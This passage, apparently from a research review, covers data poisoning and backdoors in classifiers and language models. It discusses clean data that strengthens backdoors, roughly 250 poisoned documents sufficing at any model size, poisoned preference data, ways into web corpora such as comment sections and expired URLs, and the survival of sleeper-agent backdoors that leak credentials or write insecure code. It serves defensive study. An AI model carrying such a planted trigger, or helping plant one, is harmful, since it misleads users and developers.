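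Their smallest experiment used a network that had already learned to classify MNIST digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned digits between 0 and 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7, together with 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They then put the patch on test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean digits between 0 and 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network almost never made this mistake.

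After training on the poison without the clean 0s to 4s, the network called 83.5% of *unmarked* test digits between 0 and 4 a 7. It had learned that low digits are 7s, which fits the poisoned data as well as the rule that patched digits are 7s. The clean low digits ruled out the first rule and left the second. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%, so the amount of data wasn't the cause. Extra training wasn't the cause either, since every run had 1,500 steps, and with more clean data the network saw each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38.

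The same thing happened in language models. In one experiment, the poison was 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from users with the same first name (the trigger) and all answered with obsolete bird names. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can lead a model to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the poison and asked it general questions. It wrote in the nineteenth-century manner in 8.1% of its answers to users with the trigger name. When they added 20,000 clean requests from users with other names, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The rate stayed low for other users. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 77.3%. Another language model scored the answers rather leniently, so the true rates may be lower, but it scored every model in the same way.

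Two further experiments used different kinds of poison. In the first, the poisoned examples were answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, under a system prompt that openly asks for such answers. Developers use such prompts hoping that a model will connect the bad behaviour with the request and behave well when the request is absent. In the second, the poison was lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer everything in German. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B alongside those for the digit classifier.

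| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Training on poison alone | Poison and clean data | Rate with trigger, poison alone | Rate with trigger, after adding clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 500 poisoned | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird names | Nineteenth-century manner | 600 poisoned | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grader | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | 970 poisoned | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% |
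| Number lists | Answers in German | 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% |

The grader experiment had the smallest effect, and the untrained model already gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time. But it is the closest to a real safety practice, and the mixture did more harm with a fifth of the poisoned examples. Under a normal system prompt, the rate of harmful answers was 4.5%, so a safety test without the special prompt would have missed the change.

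The attacks worked better when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. In the grader experiment, replacing the clean examples with general instructions reduced the rate of harmful answers from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems reduced it to 6.0%. In the bird-name and number-list experiments, the model learned no backdoor when the clean examples were general instructions. Clarke and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the number-list training set while keeping its size at 30,000 examples. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison, and zero when every example was poisoned.

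Some poisoned data works without any clean data mixed in. Clarke and colleagues also used a dataset of risky financial advice with a trigger prompt. With 200 or more poisoned examples and no clean data, the model gave harmful answers at least 44% of the time when the trigger prompt was present. Adding clean data mainly removed the harmful answers to prompts without the trigger.

### A regression with two features

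Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their regression has one feature for the task, such as listing numbers or naming birds, and one for the trigger. The penalty represents fine-tuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. They assume the task feature is much larger than the trigger feature, because the task shapes the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is only a name.

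Suppose that the task feature has size 3 and the trigger feature has size 1, and let the trait have strength 1 in every poisoned example. The weights then have to satisfy

$$3\beta_{\text{task}}+1\beta_{\text{trigger}}=1.$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy $3\beta_{\text{task}}+\beta_{\text{trigger}}=1$, and the penalty selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $\beta_{\text{task}}=0.3$ and $\beta_{\text{trigger}}=0.1$. The task accounts for $3\times0.3=0.9$ of the trait and the trigger for $1\times0.1=0.1$. In a later conversation that contains the trigger name but not the task, the model shows only a tenth of the trait, probably too little to notice.

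A clean example has the same task feature, no trigger and no trait, so it adds the condition

$$3\beta_{\text{task}}=0.$$

Now the task weight has to be 0 and the trigger weight 1, and the trigger accounts for the whole trait. The poisoned examples are the same as before.

With a penalty of finite strength $\lambda$, the model doesn't meet these conditions exactly. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, Clarke and colleagues derive the share of the trait that goes to the trigger:

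$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $a$ is $\lambda$ divided by the square of the task feature's size, $c$ is $\lambda$ divided by the square of the trigger feature's size, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. In the example, $a=\lambda/9$ and $c=\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L=1/(1+0.01+9)$, or just under 10%. Adding 100 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term in the denominator to about 0.01, and $L$ rises to 98%. The general formula agrees with the simple calculation. Adding just one clean example instead of 100 raises $L$ to 52%, because the penalty is weak here.

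The formula also fits several other results. Clean data from an unrelated task has $q=0$ and changes nothing. However much clean data there is, $L$ can't exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary. When the total amount of data is fixed, $L$ is highest at an intermediate share of poison. That share is one half if the clean tasks match the poisoned ones perfectly and less if they don't.

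Measurements inside the German-speaking models support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each model's internal state in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it 100 units in that direction when the trigger name was present and 51 when it wasn't, and the model never answered in German. Training on 5,000 of the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones moved it 600 units with the trigger name and hardly at all without it.

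But the regression is too simple in at least two ways. It predicts that poison alone will never give the trigger more than $a/(a+c)$ of the trait, a tenth in the example, yet 50,000 poisoned lists were enough to teach Gemma-3-4b-it to answer the trigger name in German without any clean data. It also leaves out the training algorithm. Gemma learned to answer in German with Adam but never did with plain gradient descent, and in the bird experiment plain gradient descent spread the nineteenth-century manner to all users instead of tying it to the name. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may have been too short.

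Fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch of data and testing the result can miss a backdoor that appears once the batch joins the rest of the training set. To catch it, a defender has to fine-tune on the batch together with clean data of the same kind, then test with prompts that contain the trigger. The regression also suggests that defenders could remove whatever distinguishes one source of data from another, such as a template or a name, before mixing them. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They haven't tested this as a defence, and it would work only against triggers that the defender recognises as a mark of the source.

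## How many poisoned examples are needed

Larger models look safer from poisoning if the attacker must control a fixed share of the training set, but not if the attacker needs a fixed number of examples. A common rule for pretraining is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If a backdoor needs 0.1% of the tokens, as earlier work on pretraining assumed, the attacker needs about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one, so attacks get harder as models grow. If the backdoor needs 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, larger models are no harder to poison. They may even be easier to poison, because a larger corpus draws on more places where outsiders can write.

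### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half as much text and twice as much. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

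The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

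where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was then noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for every combination of model and corpus, raising perplexity by more than 200. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

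The 250 documents hold $250\times1{,}680=420{,}000$ tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The 600-million-parameter models that trained on half the usual text had a poisoning rate of 0.007% of tokens, about 43 times the rate for the largest models, and the attack worked no better on them. (The average of 1,680 tokens is surprisingly high, since the ingredients of each document should add up to fewer than 800. The tokenizer used in training may split random strings into more pieces. A lower average would reduce all the shares but leave the count at 250.)

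"Near-constant" is a fair description, but testing three counts can't show that the requirement is exactly constant. The same attacks would have failed and succeeded if the true threshold rose from just above 100 documents for the smallest corpus to just below 250 for the largest. Because the largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, the threshold could grow as fast as roughly the fourth root of corpus size. The learning curves suggest slower growth, because they nearly coincide when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen. Even with fourth-root growth, a corpus 100 times larger than the largest one tested would need only about three times as many poisoned documents.

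### Language switching and crowded batches

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its pretraining. They resumed training from the halfway snapshot and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples. Models trained at different poisoning rates had similar attack success rates after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

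The amount of earlier clean training made little difference either. Another test started from snapshots taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and used the same learning rate for all three. Each model learned the backdoor after about four batches that contained only poisoned examples.

How the poison was spread over batches did matter. When poisoned examples filled half of a batch instead of a tenth, the attack required more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on poison for a certain number of successive steps, and each batch produces only one step, however much poison it holds. All the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights, so a second poisoned example in the batch mostly repeats the first, while one in a later batch acts on weights that have already changed. Four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 contain 4,096 poisoned examples,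 many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, although the models and behaviours differ. An outsider whose documents are scattered across a web corpus would rarely have two in the same batch, so little of the poison would be wasted this way.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answered. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Their training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each set had equal numbers of poisoned examples (harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer) and refusals (harmful requests without it), and the rest were harmless conversations.

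A formula fitted to these runs shows how weak the effect of the total is. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$, the predicted attack success rate is

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

The attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. In general, the number grows as $\log\log n$, which is hard to tell apart from a constant. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so this one is best read as a summary of the range they tested.

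When the language-switching test was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the attack exceeded an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. For Llama, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training set. Placing them at the end also worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the learning rate had shrunk towards zero by then. The number needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given behaviour and training procedure.

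### Other behaviours need other counts

In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues reported a similar experiment with an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. Their backdoor makes the agent leak the user's credentials once the date reaches a certain year. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when poison made up 49% of the training set. With about 1,000 or more, installation was common. Installation showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the training set.

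This is evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

In these runs, clean data instead helped confine the behaviour to the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 showed the behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. This resembles the finding by Clarke and colleagues that clean data can make a fixed set of poisoned examples more effective, though their smallest effective doses were about one poisoned example per batch, which is closer to a share of the data than to a fixed count.

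More complicated triggers need more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of several phrases that must all appear in the input. With nine phrases, 10,000 poisoned examples were too few for some random seeds, and with ten phrases they were too few for most. The number needed also depends on the planted behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* got only a 1.4% success rate from 2,500 poisoned documents when the behaviour was a command that an agent would run after all its later training. Therefore, 250 poisoned examples is not a general safety threshold.

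Some of the best independent evidence for the count comes from an experiment that reported only shares. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues pretrained models on web text with a little added text that favoured one company over a rival. There was no trigger. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so it is possible to convert the shares into numbers of poisoned tokens. The table pairs small and large models that received similar numbers:

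| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In each pair the share differs tenfold, but the effects are fairly close. They match least well in the middle pair, and the last pair is near the ceiling of about 20 points seen in all the models. The poison in each run was also only 40 short passages repeated many times, so the results don't measure how many different documents an attacker would need.

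### Why clean data dilutes poison so little

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel the dilution of poisoned examples in a larger corpus. They cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned.

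Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. When the poison consisted of compliant answers to harmful requests, a model ten times larger ended up about 0.15 points more harmful on a scale from 0 to 1 (assuming the regression used natural logarithms). The trend was also statistically significant for poison that taught a political bias. It was weaker for the only backdoor in the study, which made a model write insecure code in a certain year, and could have been due to chance ($p=0.13$). In the Gemma-2 family, larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, but they did not test this. They also mention that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models.

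Earlier evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues note that in a second experiment, which aimed to ruin the models' answers in general, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

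But sample efficiency can't be the main reason for the constant count, because the count barely changed when the training set grew and the model's size stayed fixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks on models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters needed no more poisoned examples when the corpus grew fourfold, and attacks on Llama needed hardly any more when its training set grew a hundredfold. Greater sample efficiency may still help the attacker, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found stronger backdoors in larger models when the corpus and the poison stayed the same.

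The formula from *DSA* suggests a better explanation, because in it the result depends on how much clean data lies near the poison, not on the total. A rare trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so doubling that text adds almost nothing that counteracts the poison. One document still isn't enough, because each training step changes the weights only slightly and later steps partly undo the change. This fits the strong effect of the learning rate. The explanation also suggests that clean data should dilute the poison if the trigger is a common phrase, but none of these experiments tested that.

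*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a more mathematical explanation. It analyses a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two clouds of data points, where a share $\pi$ of the training set is poisoned with a trigger. If the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, the trigger strength that the attacker needs is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$. If the neuron can adapt them, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength is proportional to only $\pi^{-1/4}$. Reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 43, as in the pretraining runs, would then require a trigger 2.6 times as strong if the neuron can adapt its features and 6.6 times as strong if it can't.

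The paper proposes this mechanism to explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, but it explains only part of the effect. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula still requires poisoning a fixed share of the corpus, so the number needed would grow in proportion to the corpus. The analysis also doesn't cover training on a finite number of examples, where the difference between a count and a share matters most.

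The poisoned share of the training data still matters. Poison meant to make a model worse at everything competes directly with clean text, so Halder and colleagues describe the damage as a function of the poisoning rate. The finding that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples also applies to ordinary training, not to every possible defence. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the best defence could tolerate more poisoned examples as the training set grows.

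### Poisoned preferences

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that swapping the answers in only 0.5% of preference comparisons can plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO, which uses no reward model, while methods based on PPO require at least 4%. Most of this eightfold difference comes from how the attacker chose the comparisons rather than from the training objective.

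To see why, take a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ controls how closely $p_\theta$ has to stay to $p_{\text{ref}}$. A large $m$ means training has made the preferred answer much more likely relative to the rejected one. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on clean comparisons and ranked the comparisons by $m$. They then took the highest-ranked comparisons, added a trigger to the prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

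Their dataset had 42,537 comparisons. The table shows how harmful GPT-4 judged the answers of a poisoned Llama 2 7B model to triggered prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, after five passes through the data:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Chosen at random | Chosen by $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 213 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
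| 5% | 2,127 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

On this measure, 213 selected comparisons did as much harm as 1,701 random ones. The loss function accounts for only part of this gain. The gradient of a swapped comparison contains the factor $\sigma(m)$, which can't exceed 1 and is already 0.5 when the model is indifferent between the two answers, so it can at most double from there. The selected comparisons probably also affect the model more because one answer is clearly harmful and the other is not.

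Random poison in DPO needs to be about 4% to 5% of the data, roughly the same as in PPO. The PPO figure comes from a different experiment, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), which describes its attack as effective from 5%. So comparing 0.5% with 4% compares carefully selected poison in DPO with different poison in PPO.

There are better signs that the training objective matters. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, selecting comparisons with a large difference in reward was also tried in the PPO experiment, but it did not make the attack more efficient. The attack on PPO worked with datasets containing 5% and 10% poison, but when models in the same paper were trained on those datasets by supervised fine-tuning alone, the backdoor did not generalise to new requests.

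An outsider would struggle to select comparisons this way, because ranking them requires a model trained on the clean data, and the ranking differs between models. The top-ranked comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Filtering out the poison is also difficult. A later version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), tested a filter that looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples in the model's last layer, and found no such cluster even with 5% poison.

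The attack needed far more poisoned data without a trigger. Poisoning a selected quarter of the comparisons had about the same effect as poisoning a random half. An attack without a trigger has to override what the model learns from clean comparisons about the same kind of prompt, so the poisoned share would probably matter more. But Pathmanathan and colleagues used only one dataset size, so we can't tell from their results whether a count or a share is the right measure for preference data.

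### Getting poison into a web corpus

Poisoning a model with 250 documents is a threat only if an outsider can get that many into a corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues first showed that this was possible in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever later controls an address also controls what a developer downloads from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have used this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images) for around $60.

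Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues cite this estimate and say it would amount to 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That seems too high for current corpora, since it implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of the text. In Dolma 3, the latest version, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. Altering 6.5% of those would poison about 0.004% of the corpus, still well above the 0.00016% that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter models.

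Graf and colleagues asked whether poison could also enter through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall probability is

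$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents. At that rate, an attacker would have to attempt some 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting.

The two results are not fully comparable, however. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would hold perhaps 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind for which the figure of 250 is known, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived.

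Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that is invisible in an archived page. It also depends on one set of filters, and companies with private pipelines may remove more or less. The same analysis found that attackers can't practically use online advertisements to insert poisoned text, because the extraction software doesn't save the text of advertisements.

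Graf and colleagues propose that developers drop comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to spot text added later. Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments.

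Because a backdoor needs the same number of poisoned documents at any corpus size, a filter has to catch nearly all of them when an attacker submits many. If 250 are enough and 10,000 reach the filter, it has to catch more than 97.5% of them. If the attacker submits ten times as many, it has to catch more than 99.75%. Adding clean documents to the corpus does not lower these percentages.

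## Whether planted behaviour survives later clean training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it still works after the developer has turned the model into an assistant or agent. Persistence is the degree to which planted behaviour remains after later training on clean data. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the attack success rate at the end of that training with the rate for an unpoisoned model that went through the same stages. Comparing rates before and after the clean training can mislead, because a freshly pretrained model can't yet hold a conversation or use tools, so the backdoor may have no observable effect at that point.

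Whether a backdoor survives later training matters more to a data-only attacker than to most other attackers. Someone who publishes tampered weights can simulate the victim's later training and adjust the weights until the backdoor lasts, and someone who controls the loss code can keep interfering until training ends. A person who has posted poisoned pages on the web doesn't know how the developer will train the model after pretraining, can't check whether the model learned the backdoor, and can't come back to strengthen it.

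### Why clean training often leaves a backdoor in place

Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they produce little gradient against the planted behaviour. In the two-weight classifier from the discussion of spare capacity, the clean inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the backdoored weights are $(1,3)$. The second coordinate of every clean input is zero, so the second weight stays at 3 however long clean training lasts.

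The backdoor can disappear anyway, because training also changes the first weight. The triggered input $(-1,1)$ has the score $-w_1+3$. With the logistic loss, clean training keeps raising $w_1$ to make the classifier more confident on clean inputs, and once $w_1$ passes 3, the triggered input gets its correct label again. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 190 steps. If the planted weight were 6, it would take about 4,000, because $w_1$ grows more slowly as confidence rises.

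Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the general case. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's response counts as the right answer, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. After one clean step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{clean}}\rangle,$$

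where $g_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and $g_{\text{clean}}$ the gradient of the clean loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, the clean step does nothing to the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, it weakens the backdoor, and if they agree, it strengthens it. The formula describes a single small step, and both gradients can change a great deal over thousands of steps.

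Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples and gives the developer the weights. This threat differs from data poisoning, but the attacker still plants the behaviour through ordinary supervised training. In all three models the gradients opposed each other at the start, so the formula predicted that clean training would erode the behaviour. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, attack success had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Clean reinforcement learning then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the one-point changes could easily be chance.

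Fine-tuning also erodes backdoors in image classifiers. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a classifier for German traffic signs that is later fine-tuned on Belgian ones. A backdoor learned from poisoned images faded slowly, while one written into the weights by hand was gone after one epoch.

More aggressive clean training removes more of the planted behaviour, but it also damages behaviour the developer wants to keep. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports tests on world models, which are networks that predict the results of an agent's actions and can be used to train its controller. After gentle clean fine-tuning of a poisoned world model, the controller scored 952 in normal conditions and 17 when the trigger was present. With a learning rate thirty times higher, the scores were 648 and 670. But the same treatment cut the score of an unpoisoned model from 957 to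 156.

Later training that preserves a model's old skills can also preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the success rate of a backdoor designed to survive such training fell to 67% after training on programming and mathematics, and accuracy on the model's original task was 81%. When the training mix also contained clean examples of the original task, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time.

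### *Sleeper Agents* and a replication

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), drew attention to the persistence of planted behaviour in language models. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when the prompt contained a certain trigger, for example by writing insecure code. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that brought out bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. The backdoors survived, more often in larger models. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

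The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication that complicates these findings. The team trained two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team deleted that reasoning. The original study had found that this method made backdoors more durable.

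| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replication confirms that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning. It contradicts the original on scratchpad reasoning, which made backdoors less durable here. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, but the effect of size remains unsettled, since Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two other studies in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one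 learning rate, but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The team used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and the models lost some of their other abilities.

The backdoor was not entirely gone in the pirate results either, since it came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. The same can happen in the two-weight classifier. Clean training hid its backdoor by raising the first weight past 3 but left the second weight unchanged, so later training that lowered the first weight would bring the backdoor back. In several of the team's runs, the backdoor faded and then returned within a single course of ordinary fine-tuning, which the team cannot explain.

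These experiments used far more poisoned data than an outsider could realistically supply. The most persistent backdoor came from 50,000 triggered examples and the others from more than 200,000 each, all in fine-tuning. The results show what can happen to heavily trained behaviour, but they may not predict well what happens to a backdoor learned from a few scattered web pages.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

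Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, similarly object to *Sleeper Agents* because they doubt that a real attacker would have access between pretraining and safety training, so they poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poison consisted of conversations in other models' chat formats, since an outsider wouldn't know which format the developer would use. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and clean preference training (DPO).

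Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

- Writing gibberish after a trigger survived best. After both clean stages, some models produced gibberish for practically every triggered prompt. Without the trigger their text was as fluent as that of unpoisoned models.
- Repeating the contents of the prompt after a trigger, which could expose private instructions, also survived. Given ten tries, all but the smallest model leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
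- Favouring one product over another, or one false factual claim over the truth, survived without any trigger. The test compared the model's probabilities for two prepared answers, so it shows a shift in preference and doesn't give the rate at which users would see a biased answer.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not work. The poisoned chatbots were no less safe than the clean ones.

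Zhang and colleagues explain the last result by saying that the models had never learned the behaviour, so it isn't evidence that safety training removed it. Even before post-training, the models couldn't give a coherent answer to a harmful request containing the trigger, and afterwards the trigger often made their text incoherent. They were trained on only about 5% of the data used in a full run for this type of model, so a more capable model might learn the behaviour.

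For the gibberish behaviour, Zhang and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens. The result at 0.01% was close to that at 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001% (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contain 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts, so the two studies' results are fairly consistent on how much poison this crude behaviour takes.

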